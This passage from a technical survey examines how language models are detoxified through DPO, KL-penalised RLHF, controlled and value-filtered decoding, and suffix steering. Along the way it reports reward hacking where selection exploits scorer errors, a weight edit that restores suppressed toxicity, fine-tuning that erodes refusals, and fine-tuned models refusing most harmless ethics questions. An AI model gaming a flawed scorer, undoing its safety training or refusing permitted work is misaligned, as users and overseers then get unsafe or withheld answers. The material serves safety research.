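DPO has no separate reward model, but *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) argues that it can fit only those rewards that the language model can express through its probabilities. If people's preferences don't match any of these rewards, DPO can only approximate them. DPO also learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, so its loss can improve while the model's own replies remain toxic. Developers will notice this only if they generate new replies and score them.

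### The KL penalty and when to stop

The strength of the KL penalty, β, determines how far training can reduce toxicity even if everything else works perfectly. Suppose 3% of the base model's replies are toxic, and the reward is 1 for a non-toxic reply and 0 for a toxic one. By the formula for the best solution to the RLHF objective, the share of toxic replies after training is

0.03 / (0.03 + 0.97 × exp(1/β))

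At the optimum, the share of toxic replies is 1.1% for β = 1, 0.4% for β = 0.5 and about one in 700,000 for β = 0.1. Real training does not reach this optimum, but the example shows how sensitive the result is to β. The result also depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Li and colleagues used β = 0.05 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO, but neither value is a safe default for a different reward.

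Toxicity hardly changes if β is too high, but if β is too low, the model can start producing repetitive or garbled text, with higher perplexity and less varied wording. Lu and colleagues measured variety as the ratio of distinct word pairs to text length, which fell from 0.85 to 0.80 with both PPO and Quark.

A penalty on average drift can miss large changes on unusual prompts. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* and measure KL divergence on the prompts used to test safety, toxicity and similar qualities. Larger drift on these prompts often went with worse results. Developers should therefore measure divergence separately on hostile and ordinary prompts.

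Researchers also use different rules for stopping. Li and colleagues trained for three passes over the data. Lee and colleagues stopped when the loss on held-out pairs stopped improving, after about 6,000 of their 24,576 pairs. That loss measures how well the model separates the two texts in a pair, which is only indirectly related to how toxic its own replies are. A safer approach is to generate replies at regular intervals during training and check their toxicity with an independent classifier, along with perplexity and refusals. If the reward is still rising but the independent toxicity score has stopped falling, further training is probably doing more harm than good.

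### What changes inside the model

Lee and colleagues also examined whether DPO removes the features that produce toxic text. They concentrated on a part of each transformer layer called the MLP, which contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron has a key vector k and a value vector v. (These are fixed weights, unlike the keys and values that a model stores for each token of the conversation.) If x is the internal state on entering the MLP, the MLP adds

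Σ mᵢ vᵢ, with mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

to that state. The activation mᵢ depends on how closely x matches the neuron's key vector, and σ is a fixed non-linear function. The value vector then makes some tokens more likely and others less likely.

To find the neurons involved in toxicity, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal states. It was right 94% of the time. They then looked for value vectors that pointed in the same direction as the probe, and many of these promoted swear words and insults.

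After DPO, these vectors were almost unchanged, but the toxic neurons activated less strongly. Very small adjustments throughout the network had together shifted its internal state, which now matched those neurons' key vectors less closely. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic features without removing them. To test this, they multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about the level before DPO, with no loss of fluency. An attacker would need access to the weights to do the same.

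Yang and colleagues corrected part of this account. In the original models, they set the activations of the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity to their values after DPO and left all other neurons unchanged. If DPO worked mainly by making these neurons less active, this change should have reproduced most of its effect. It reproduced 24% in GPT-2 medium, 16% in Mistral-7B and only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

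The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, 52% to 58% of them contributed less to the toxic direction and the others contributed more, with a net reduction. The helpful shifts came from toxic neurons becoming less active and "anti-toxic" neurons, which point the opposite way, becoming more active. Transferring only these helpful shifts to the original models lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in Llama and Gemma. These findings depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues tried several directions in GPT-2 medium, the same neuron could be toxic along one and anti-toxic along another.

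Both groups conjecture that the KL penalty explains why the changes are so small and widespread, and they agree that the toxic features survive DPO. *MetaSteer* (2026) describes DPO as having roughly the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the model's final internal state, which would make it similar to steering. Yang and colleagues matched or exceeded DPO's reduction in toxicity by editing activations directly, without training, but the output overlapped less with reference text.

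It is less clear where in the network toxicity is concentrated. Lee and colleagues found their most toxic value vectors between layers 12 and 19 of the 24 in GPT-2 medium. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) found toxicity mainly in the MLPs of the first and last layers of instruction-tuned models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, try to remove the toxic features instead of bypassing them. Their method, REPO, also uses pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. They train a small classifier to predict from the language model's internal state at each token whether the text is toxic, while training the language model to make the two kinds of text indistinguishable. A KL penalty on the non-toxic text preserves normal behaviour. On Lee and colleagues' dataset of pairs, REPO reduced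 GPT-2 small's toxicity to 0.096, compared with 0.151 for DPO. They also report that REPO resists attempts to restore toxicity by fine-tuning, including on as few as ten toxic examples. They tested only GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Gemma 2B, so it is unclear whether erasure works as well in much larger models.

### Toxicity after further training

If the toxic features are still present, later training can bring toxic output back even when nobody intends it. Kini and colleagues compared instruction-tuned models with versions that developers had trained further to reason step by step. They used the toxic prompts from *DecodingTrust* and scored the final answers with Perspective API:

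| Model | Toxicity with neutral instructions | Toxicity with instructions to avoid toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 17.7% | 13.5% |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 31.4% | 20.9% |
| After fine-tuning on worked reasoning examples | 41.9% | 40.9% |

The fine-tuned models refused 83% of harmless ethics questions and answered almost no factual questions correctly, so their toxicity may partly reflect general damage. The increase in toxicity after reinforcement learning is smaller but harder to dismiss. It suggests that rewarding correct answers but not civility can weaken earlier training against toxicity.

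Safety can also decline without a matching rise in toxicity. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a Llama model complied with more harmful requests the longer it trained on Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset, while the average toxicity of its replies changed much less. A refusal test therefore cannot replace a toxicity test, or vice versa.

Widely used chat models still produce toxic text in stress tests, even after their developers have aligned them. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) tested three Llama 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B, all aligned models from 2024, with prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. Between 34% and 40% of the replies were toxic. The researchers intended this as a stress test, so the rate in ordinary conversations should be much lower. A developer who starts from such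 a model should still measure its toxicity before further training and again after each round.

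## Controlled decoding: changing the choice of each token

Like RLHF, controlled decoding aims for a higher reward while staying close to the base model, but it uses a prefix scorer to adjust next-token probabilities during generation. The adjustment is mathematically simple, but training an accurate scorer has proved harder. If the scorer is inaccurate, strong control can give worse results than weak control.

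### The exponential rule

Mudgal and colleagues define the value V of a partly written reply as the average reward of the finished reply if the base model writes the rest. The reward arrives only at the end, for example from a toxicity classifier. For each possible next token z, let p(z) be the base model's probability and V(z) the value after adding z. V₀ is the value before the choice. The new probabilities π(z) should maximise

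J(π) = λ × Σ π(z) [V(z) − V₀] − KL(π ‖ p)

The sum is the expected improvement, and the KL divergence is the penalty for departing from the base model. A larger λ allows more drift for the same improvement, so a large λ corresponds to a small β in RLHF.

Writing out the KL divergence and combining the two parts gives

J(π) = Σ π(z) log [p(z) exp(λ(V(z) − V₀)) / π(z)]

Now let q(z) = p(z) exp(λV(z)) / Z, where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then

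J(π) = −KL(π ‖ q) + log Z − λV₀

Only the KL term depends on π. It reaches its best value, zero, when π equals q, so the solution is

π(z) ∝ p(z) × exp(λV(z))

As an example, take a reply that begins "People who disagree with you are". The reward is 1 for a non-toxic reply and 0 for a toxic one, and the model has only three possible next words:

| Next word | Base probability | Value | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 20 |
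|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiots | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.000002 |
| often | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| not | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

For λ = 5, the three weights are 0.6 × e¹ = 1.6, 0.3 × e⁴·⁵ = 27.0 and 0.1 × e⁴ = 5.5. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.05, 0.79 and 0.16. As with RLHF, no finite setting of λ reduces the probability of "idiots" to zero.

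### How this differs from RLHF

RLHF's objective covers whole replies, whereas this one covers a single token at a time. The solutions look alike but are not the same. Under RLHF's solution, the probability of the next token is proportional to

p(z) × average of exp(λr)

where r is the reward, λ is 1/β, and the average covers all the ways in which the base model might finish the reply. Controlled decoding uses exp(λ × average of r) instead.

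Suppose a safe token always leads to a reward of 0.5, while a risky token leads to a reward of either 0 or 1 with equal probability. With λ = 5, controlled decoding multiplies both tokens' probabilities by 12 before rescaling. RLHF's solution multiplies the safe token's probability by 12 and the risky token's by 75, because a trained model would also be more likely to produce the good endings later in the reply. The value V leaves out this effect because it is calculated as if the base model finishes the reply without any control.

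The token-level rule is much easier to compute because it requires only one value for each token in the vocabulary, whereas sampling exactly from RLHF's solution would require an average over every possible ending.

### Training the prefix scorer

Nobody can calculate the true values for a real model, so developers train a scorer to estimate them. Mudgal and colleagues compare two training methods, CD-FUDGE and CD-Q.

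CD-FUDGE is named after FUDGE, a method Yang and Klein published in 2021. The base model writes complete replies to a set of prompts, and a reward model rates each one. The scorer then learns to predict that rating from every prefix of the reply. In the example, the text before the choice has a value of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.47. But each reply in the training data is rated 0 or 1, so the scorer must average over many similar replies to reach 0.47. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this training converges to the true values if the replies come from the base model.

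CD-Q avoids some of this noise with a Bellman update, a technique from reinforcement learning that calculates the value of one step from the values of the next:

V(text so far) = Σ p(z) × V(text so far + z)

For a finished reply, the value is the reward. In the example, the scorer's estimates for the three words give a training target of 0.47 directly. CD-Q can learn from existing replies from any source, but it needs the base model's next-token probabilities to calculate the targets. Because the targets come from the scorer that is still in training, errors in later values can spread to earlier ones.

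### Token by token or in blocks

The most direct way to use the scorer is to apply the exponential rule before every token. The alternative is blockwise control, which combines the scorer with best-of-K:

1. The base model writes K different continuations of M tokens each.
2. The scorer rates the text up to the end of each continuation.
3. The program keeps the continuation with the highest value and discards the others.
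4. The process repeats from there until the reply is complete.

If the block length M covers the whole reply, this method is ordinary best-of-K with the prefix scorer ranking the replies. With shorter blocks, the user can start reading after the first M tokens, whereas best-of-K must finish all K replies before showing one.

Blockwise control also needs fewer samples than best-of-K on whole replies, because it selects several times within a reply. Mudgal and colleagues bound its KL divergence by applying the best-of-K formula to each block. For a reply of three blocks with K = 6, the bound is 2.9, about the same as for best-of-50 on the whole reply, but the model generates the equivalent of 6 replies instead of 50.

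### Comparisons with PPO, DPO and IPO

Mudgal and colleagues tested these methods on PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model from 2023, with a fine-tuned copy of it as the scorer. For comparison, they also tested best-of-K, PPO, DPO and IPO (identity preference optimisation, a variant of DPO with different regularisation). They ran each method at several strengths and compared the results at equal KL divergence from the base model. They measured divergence over whole replies, which favours PPO, DPO and IPO because these methods optimise it directly. For best-of-K and blockwise control, they used upper bounds on the divergence, so the actual values may be smaller.

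The first task was to write longer replies. A program can measure length exactly, so no method could gain by exploiting a flawed reward model, though length has nothing to do with safety. Blockwise CD-Q with K = 6 matched best-of-50 in length and KL divergence. Token-level control had a better trade-off between the two than DPO and IPO. Blockwise control with CD-FUDGE did worse, probably because its length predictions were much noisier than CD-Q's.

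The second task used a reward model trained on the Helpful and Harmless dataset. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, compared the replies with the base model's. Token-level control helped little. Blockwise control did much better than PPO and IPO, but not as well as best-of-K. On a third task, summarising Reddit posts, blockwise CD-Q did better than IPO but worse than best-of-K.

The prefix scorers' accuracy may explain why control worked less well on the second task. On held-out pairs from the Helpful and Harmless dataset, CD-Q and CD-FUDGE matched the human choice about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model. Mudgal and colleagues attribute the scorers' low accuracy to noisy training data. These tests used complete replies, which should be easier to judge than partial ones. Best-of-K needs no prefix scorer because it applies the reward model to finished text.

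Their other experiments concern practical choices:

- **Block size.** Blocks shorter than 32 tokens generally gave a worse trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. The researchers did not test longer ones.
- **Changing the base model.** The CD-Q scorer worked without retraining on two other PaLM 2 models, where it performed about as well as best-of-K. This says little about transfer to a different family of models.
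- **Adding control to DPO.** A DPO model with blockwise control and K = 8 did about as well as blockwise control alone with K = 32. About half of the combined KL divergence came from DPO.
- **Adding a second objective.** Control for helpfulness and harmlessness made replies longer. A penalty on length corrected this without any retraining, but it lowered the win rate for helpfulness and harmlessness.

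Mudgal and colleagues did not measure toxicity or privacy separately. Their reward model combined helpfulness and harmlessness in one score, so a more helpful reply could score higher without being less toxic. The instructions for the PaLM 2-L judge list qualities such as helpfulness, politeness and honesty but never mention harm or personal information. The researchers also report that alignment methods improved safety inconsistently. They show that blockwise control can raise a chosen reward efficiently, but a developer who wants fewer insults or leaks would have to train a scorer for that purpose and test it.

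### Value-filtered decoding

The exponential rule also changes replies that need no correction. Suppose "idiots" were harmless, and the three options had values of 0.80, 0.95 and 0.90. Any of them would probably lead to an acceptable reply, but with λ = 5 the rule would still lower the probability of the first from 0.60 to 0.43. Over hundreds of tokens, such changes can alter a reply's content and style for very little gain in safety.

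Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, replace the exponential weighting with a threshold c:

π(z) = p(z) / Z if V(z) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

The reward is 1 for a safe reply and 0 for an unsafe one, so V is the probability that the finished reply is safe. Z is the sum of the base model's probabilities for the tokens that pass.

With the original values and a threshold of 0.5, the filter removes "idiots" and gives "often" a probability of 0.75 and "not" 0.25. "Often" is three times as likely as "not", as in the base model, while the exponential rule makes it five times as likely. If every token passes, the probabilities don't change.

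The exponential rule can keep the average value of the next token above a limit, which allows bad tokens some probability if good ones compensate, whereas the filter applies the limit to every token. The filter can change the base model's distribution more at a given step. In the example, its KL divergence from the base model is 0.92, compared with 0.72 for the exponential rule with λ = 5. Its advantage comes from the steps where it leaves the distribution unchanged.

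If the values are exact, the filter never makes the model less safe on average, because it removes only tokens with low values. But a threshold of 0.3 guarantees only that a safe ending remains at least 30% likely after each token, so the finished reply may still be unsafe.

### A bound on unnecessary interventions

Einbinder and colleagues also prove a limit on how often the filter disturbs replies that would have been safe. If s is the share of safe replies that the base model gives to a prompt, then among those safe replies

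probability that V ever falls below c ≤ c/(1 − c) × (1 − s)/s

For c = 0.3 and s = 0.9, this gives 0.3/0.7 × 0.1/0.9 = 4.8%, so the filter would interfere with at most about one in 21 replies that needed no correction.

The proof tracks the odds that a reply will end unsafely as each token is added. The odds start at 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, and the filter intervenes only if they rise above 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, which is 21 times as high. Among replies that end safely, the next token leaves the odds unchanged on average, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 coin and plays fair games without borrowing has at most a 1 in 21 chance of ever reaching 21 coins, so the filter intervenes in at most 1 in 21 of these replies.

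The limit is much weaker for risky prompts. If only half of the replies to a prompt are safe, the same threshold could disturb up to 43% of them.

The bound requires exact values, but a trained scorer provides only estimates. A single estimate that is too low can trigger an intervention, and a long reply has hundreds of tokens where this can happen. In Einbinder and colleagues' tests, the scorers separated safe from unsafe replies well, but their estimated probabilities were off by 13 to 20 percentage points on average. Putting such estimates into the formula would give a limit that does not hold.

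The researchers repair this with calibration, which sets the threshold from observed replies instead of the formula:

1. The base model answers a set of new prompts, and a judge selects the safe replies.
2. The scorer rates each safe reply after every token, and the program records the lowest value.
3. The developer chooses α, the highest acceptable rate of unnecessary interventions.
4. The program sets the highest threshold at which few enough of the recorded minimums fall below it.

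With 860 safe replies and α = 5%, at most 42 may have a minimum below the threshold. The rate of unnecessary interventions on future replies will then be at most 5% on average, however poor the scorer is. A poor scorer gives a lower threshold, which removes fewer unsafe tokens.

Calibration assumes that future prompts resemble those in the calibration set. A developer who calibrates on ordinary questions and then deploys the model among hostile users loses the guarantee. The guarantee also limits only how often the method interferes with safe replies, not how many unsafe replies get through.

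### How much safety the filter adds

Einbinder and colleagues tested the method with Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 4 E4B, two of which were instruction-tuned. The scorer is a small network that reads the model's internal states, so this version needs access to more than next-token probabilities. They trained the scorer on 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 replies each.

At every step, the program draws one token and keeps it if it passes. Otherwise it draws up to 39 more and takes the first that passes, or the one with the highest value if none does. Results on prompts from the Helpful and Harmless dataset show how much α matters:

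| Allowed unnecessary interventions (α) | Safe replies | Helpful replies | Replies left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 84% | – | 100% |
| 5% | 83% | 50% | 83% |
| 25% | 90% | 48% | 64% |
| 45% | 94% | 45% | 44% |
| 65% | 96% | 43% | 31% |
| 85% | 96% | 42% | 13% |

With the strictest limit on unnecessary interventions, safety was not measurably different from the base model's, given a standard error of almost 3 percentage points. Substantial gains required a limit of 25% or more. The same was true on BeaverTails, another set of safety prompts, where the share of safe replies was 86% without the filter, 87% with α = 5% and 93% with α = 65%.

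The 5% setting failed even though it changed 17% of all replies. Safe replies can account for only about 4 percentage points of that, so the filter must have changed most of the unsafe replies without making them safe. A low threshold removes only the worst tokens, and the model can still reach an unsafe ending through other tokens. Some interventions made replies less safe. In one example from Einbinder and colleagues, the base model declined to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, while the filtered version began to describe its contents.

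Some of the fall in helpfulness consists of refusals that a developer would want, because the judge counted a reply as helpful if it did what the user asked, even when the user asked for help with a crime.

The filter stayed closer to the base model's replies than the exponential rule and two other decoding methods did at the same level of safety. The other methods changed every reply. The filter balanced safety and helpfulness as well as or better than they did on two datasets, but no better on the third, PKU-SafeRLHF.

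Two features of the evaluation limit these results. Llama-3.1-8B both labelled the scorer's training data and judged the final replies, so the filter may have learned what this particular model labels safe. The researchers agreed with the judge on 256 of 280 examples, which is reassuring but does not rule this out. The judge's definition of "unsafe" was also broader than toxicity, covering instructions for crimes as well as slurs and harassment, and it did not mention private information.

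### Errors in the scorer

Small errors in the estimates should affect a threshold rule less than an exponential rule, because an error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold. In the example with "idiots", "often" and "not", a threshold of 0.5 gives the same result as long as each estimate is off by less than 0.3. With the exponential rule and λ = 5, errors of 0.1 could lower the probability of "often" from 0.79 to 0.58. The threshold rule loses this advantage when many tokens have values close to the threshold.

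Einbinder and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the scorer's estimates. The filter produced more safe replies than the exponential rule in 14 of 15 comparisons:

| Dataset | Filter, no added noise | Filter, most noise | Exponential rule, no added noise | Exponential rule, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | 93.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 93.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
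| BeaverTails | 92.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 87.0% |

However, the filter was already safer without added noise, and on two of the three datasets it lost more safety than the exponential rule as the noise increased. These results are stronger evidence that the filter is safer at the chosen settings than that it is robust to noise. The settings also matter, since the exponential rule ran at λ = 0.2, the weakest strength in the study, while the filter's α ranged from 45% to 85%.

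### When stronger control makes replies worse

A scorer's errors can do more harm than random noise, because picking the highest-scoring candidate favours those that the scorer has overrated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. The paper uses the term "reward hacking" for cases where stronger selection keeps raising the score while the quality it should measure declines.

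One experiment used 60,000 replies from Pythia-1.4B to a single prompt and made the score misleading only for the top-scoring 5%, where a higher score meant lower quality. A random reply has a 5% chance of falling in that group, but the chance that at least one of 50 replies does is 92%, and best-of-50 will then choose a reply from the group. So even if a scorer is right about 95% of replies, best-of-50 can still choose a wrongly scored one most of the time. From about 50 samples onwards, a more cautious selection method achieved about 10% higher true quality than best-of-n.

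Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-n and some related methods, true quality changes direction at most once as selection becomes stronger. It may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. Reward hacking is therefore common but not inevitable, and when quality rises and then falls, there is a single best selection strength.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds that setting from a sample of replies that each have two scores, the one the program uses for selection and a more trustworthy one from people or a stronger model. One method they apply it to is soft best-of-n, which draws one of n replies at random with weights of exp(λ × score), similar to the exponential rule for tokens. Raising λ improves quality as long as higher scores still go with higher true quality among the replies that the method currently selects. Once that correlation reaches zero,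 raising λ further reduces quality. If the score is misleading throughout, the best λ is zero, which means ignoring the score.

The experiments used a trained reward model to measure "true" quality and much smaller ones to produce the flawed scores, some of them trained with 25% of the labels deliberately wrong. This makes the decline easy to measure, but it doesn't show how soon a good toxicity classifier would start to give misleading scores.

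Filtering out unsafe replies before the selection does not solve the problem. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) sampled up to 256 replies from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 714 hostile prompts. They removed the replies that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, flagged as unsafe. From the rest, they selected the reply with the highest score from a reward model and checked it with an independent classifier. With the Beaver reward model, the share of selected replies that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. With the Skywork reward model, it fell to 6.8%.

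The replies and the filter were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the ranking. Beaver more often gave its highest score to an unsafe reply that the filter had missed. In an extreme case, 1% of the base model's replies are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe reply. Best-of-100 would then select an unsafe reply 63% of the time, and best-of-500 more than 99% of the time, even though the filter's average accuracy would look excellent.

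These studies concern complete replies. Wachi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that methods which repeatedly steer a reply towards high scores may amplify errors more. Blockwise control does this by repeatedly picking the highest-scoring of K continuations, and its scorer may be less accurate than the reward model. Mudgal and colleagues kept KL divergences below 10 because models noticeably overfit the reward beyond that point. Value-filtered decoding should be less prone to this problem because it accepts the first token that passes instead of searching for the highest score, but it still lets through unsafe tokens that the scorer overrates.

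A developer can look for the turning point as in RLHF training, by generating replies at several values of λ, K or c and rating them with an independent classifier.

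## Suffix steering: using the model's judgement of its own draft

Controlled decoding requires developers to train a prefix scorer, which must rate a reply before it is complete. Suffix steering waits for a finished draft, uses the language model itself to judge it, and changes the model's internal states along the gradient of that judgement. Cai and colleagues presented the method, which they call SelfControl, at a 2024 workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference. It reduced toxicity in a chat model that had already been through RLHF, but a comparison with random directions suggests that much of the gain may come from trying several drafts.

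### From a question to a gradient

The method handles one request at a time:

1. The model drafts a reply. The program keeps the keys and values that each layer stored for the tokens of the prompt.
2. The program appends a question about the draft, called the suffix, such as "Was the last response toxic?"
3. It reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token and turns them into a score.
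4. It calculates the gradient of the score with respect to the stored keys and values.
5. It adds a multiple of the gradient to them, and the model writes a new draft. The program tries several multiples until one raises the score enough.
6. It returns to step 2 with the new draft, and stops early if no multiple helps.

If P₊ is the probability of the wanted answer ("No" in this case) and P₋ that of the unwanted one, the score is

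S = sigmoid(log P₊ − log P₋) = P₊ / (P₊ + P₋)

Suppose the model gives "No" a probability of 2% and "Yes" 18%, with the other 80% spread over the rest of the vocabulary. The score is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.18), or 0.10. The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so neither word has to be the most probable continuation.

The gradient contains one number for every entry in the stored keys and values. Each number gives the rate at which the score would change if that entry increased slightly. With H for all the entries together and γ for the step size, the update is

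H_new = H + γ × ∇S

The program changes only the entries that belong to the prompt. Every token of the new draft depends on them, so the change affects the whole reply. The paper's formulas apply the gradient to keys and values, but its pseudo-code applies it to the hidden states passed between layers, so anyone who reimplements the method has to choose between the two.

The program calculates the gradient with the draft held fixed, so the gradient points towards states in which the model would judge the same text more favourably, not necessarily states in which it would write better text. The two often coincide, because a model whose states are closer to "not toxic" should also choose milder words. But this isn't mathematically guaranteed, and the program can check it only when the model writes the next draft.

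### The step-size search

The right step size varies between requests because the size of the gradient depends on the score S. By the chain rule, the gradient of S equals S × (1 − S) times the gradient of the log-odds. This factor is 0.25 when the model is undecided (S = 0.5) and about 0.01 when S is 0.01, so the gradient is weak for drafts that the model rates as clearly toxic.

Cai and colleagues therefore search for the step size. The program tries an initial value, has the model write a complete reply and scores it. If the new score exceeds the old one by a set threshold, the program accepts the step. Otherwise it multiplies the step size by a constant and tries again, up to a maximum number of attempts.

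This rule limits unnecessary interventions. No score can exceed 1, so if the threshold is 0.05, a draft that already scores 0.96 cannot improve enough and the reply stays as it was. However, if the model wrongly classifies a harmless reply as toxic, the search will change it.

The method is slow because each attempt requires a whole new reply. In Cai and colleagues' timing test, generation took 5.8 seconds without control and 54.6 seconds with suffix steering. As with best-of-K, the user sees nothing until the search is over. Extra iterations may also bring little improvement. In a test that made replies less angry, average anger on a scale from 0 to 5 fell from 2.02 to 1.59, then rose to 1.65 over three iterations.

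### Compressing the search into a prefix controller

A prefix controller avoids the search at the time of use. It consists of trainable vectors that the program places in front of the prompt in every layer, where they act like extra tokens. (It is unrelated to the prefix scorer of controlled decoding.)

To train one, developers first run suffix steering on a set of prompts and record the final internal states H*. They then adjust the controller until it produces similar states without a search, by minimising the average squared difference over N prompts:

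L = (1/N) × Σ (H*ᵢ − H_prefix,ᵢ)²

Cai and colleagues keep a training example only if the steered reply scores better than the original by a set margin. They make this comparison using the uncontrolled model's internal states, which removes cases where steering only made the judge more lenient. They also discard examples whose states grew too large relative to the originals, because such states could make the text less fluent. One graphics card with 45 GB of memory was enough for training.

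Generation took 5.82 seconds with a prefix controller, half a percent longer than without control. A controller can learn only what the recorded changes have in common, but this seems to be enough for toxicity. On Llama-2-7b-chat, Meta's 7-billion-parameter chat model from 2023, suffix steering lowered the toxicity score by 0.155 and the prefix controller lowered it by 0.126, or 81% as much.

On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, suffix steering raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 26.6% to 37.3%, while the prefix controller reached only 27.1%. Cai and colleagues suspect that 100 training examples were too few for the controller. Another possible reason is that each problem needs a different correction, whereas most toxic replies need much the same one. If so, a controller should work well for requirements that apply to every request in the same way, and badly for those that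 depend on the details of the request.

A prefix controller also acts on every request, including those where the search would have left the reply unchanged. Developers need to count the controller's unnecessary interventions separately.

### Results on toxicity

Cai and colleagues tested the methods on toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations with Perspective API:

| Method | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
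|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.440 | 0.427 |
| Instruction to be polite | 0.415 | 0.452 |
| Reading vector (fixed) | 0.460 | 0.333 |
| Contrast vector (computed per request) | 0.423 | 0.354 |
| Model Arithmetic (decoding) | 0.336 | – |
| Suffix steering | 0.285 | 0.282 |
| Prefix controller | 0.314 | 0.259 |

The two vector methods steer the model without a suffix, using the difference between its internal states for contrasting statements. An instruction to be polite had little effect on Llama-2 and made Mistral slightly worse.

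Model Arithmetic was the closest competitor to suffix steering on Llama-2, but it raised perplexity from 1.90 to 3.77. On the newer Llama-3.1-8B, it had the lowest toxicity of all the methods but very high perplexity. Suffix steering therefore did not always achieve the lowest toxicity, but it reduced toxicity with less damage to the text.

Perplexity doesn't measure whether a continuation still fits the prompt, and the published examples vary in how well they do. One prompt began a sentence complaining, with a swear word, that a man was not leading. The uncontrolled model called him an idiot, which scored 0.903 for toxicity. The steered version continued "he's just talking", a good correction that scored 0.030. In another example, a crude comparison of body parts became a discussion of "diagonal skull measurement", which is fluent and harmless but meaningless. When asked to continue a string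 of insults, the prefix controller produced a refusal that began by saying it was only an AI assistant. All three outcomes count as lower toxicity, so a developer would want to know how often each occurs.

Llama-2-7b-chat had already been through RLHF, and it still scored 0.440 on these prompts. Adding steering lowered the score to 0.285. The experiment does not test whether steering could replace RLHF, which would require taking a model without RLHF and applying steering to one copy and RLHF to another.

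The method also probably wouldn't work as well on such a model. Cai and colleagues present suffix steering as a way to avoid human annotation, and a developer does only have to write a new question for each new requirement, without labelling any data. But the model has to understand the question and know what people consider toxic, and chat models get part of this ability from training on human examples and preferences.

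### How much the gradient contributes

Cai and colleagues tested the method with a random direction in place of the gradient, keeping the step-size search. On Llama-2, the toxicity score was 0.264, lower than the 0.285 with the real gradient.

A random direction can help even though it contains no information about toxicity. Each change to the internal states produces a somewhat different reply, and the program keeps a reply only if the model rates it clearly better. If each new draft had a 25% chance of passing, at least one of ten independent drafts would pass 94% of the time. With random directions, the method resembles best-of-K, but it varies the drafts by randomly disturbing the states instead of by random sampling, and it uses the model's own answer as the scorer.

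The gradient may still be useful despite this result. A good direction could produce an acceptable draft in fewer attempts even if the final toxicity is the same, which would matter because the method multiplies running time by nine. The more informative comparison is with ordinary best-of-K, using the same question and the same number of drafts. If best-of-K performed as well, a developer could do without gradients and access to the internal states, and use the method through a provider's interface that reports token probabilities.

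The prefix controller offers some evidence that the steered states themselves matter, because it reduces toxicity without any search at inference time. But the controller starts from the prompt "You are an assistant", which may itself have an effect. In the emotion tests, scores were much lower when the same neutral prompt was added to the reading vector, for example 0.99 instead of 1.85 for anger and 1.31 instead of 3.38 for fear, although these figures may come from different sets of prompts. A neutral prompt without any training would be a useful baseline for toxicity too.

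### Results on private email addresses

For privacy, the researchers used the memorisation test from *DecodingTrust* with five example addresses in the prompt:

| Method | Correct addresses | Correct domains |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 58 | 99 |
| System prompt | 57 | 98 |
| Contrast vector | 28 | 83 |
| Suffix steering | 0 | 0 |
| Prefix controller | 0 | 0 |

The paper's abstract describes this as a 48.2% improvement that completely removes privacy leakage. The percentage appears to be 28/58, the share of correct addresses that still leaked with the contrast vector, the next-best method.

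Cai and colleagues do not state which model they tested or how many prompts they used, though the 99 correct domains imply at least 99. With 100 prompts, zero leaks would be compatible with a true leakage rate of up to about 3% (with 95% confidence). "Completely" is therefore too strong, even for this one type of prompt. They also made only one attempt per address, in a fixed format.

With the contrast vector, the model still gave the right domain 83 times but the right address only 28 times, so it apparently kept writing addresses but got more of them wrong. That protects the person asked about, although a message sent to a wrong address at the right company may reach somebody else. With suffix steering, the correct domain disappeared too. Nearly every uncontrolled reply contained that domain, so the examples in the prompt probably showed it, and the model could have copied it without having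 memorized anything. Its absence suggests that the model stopped giving addresses altogether.

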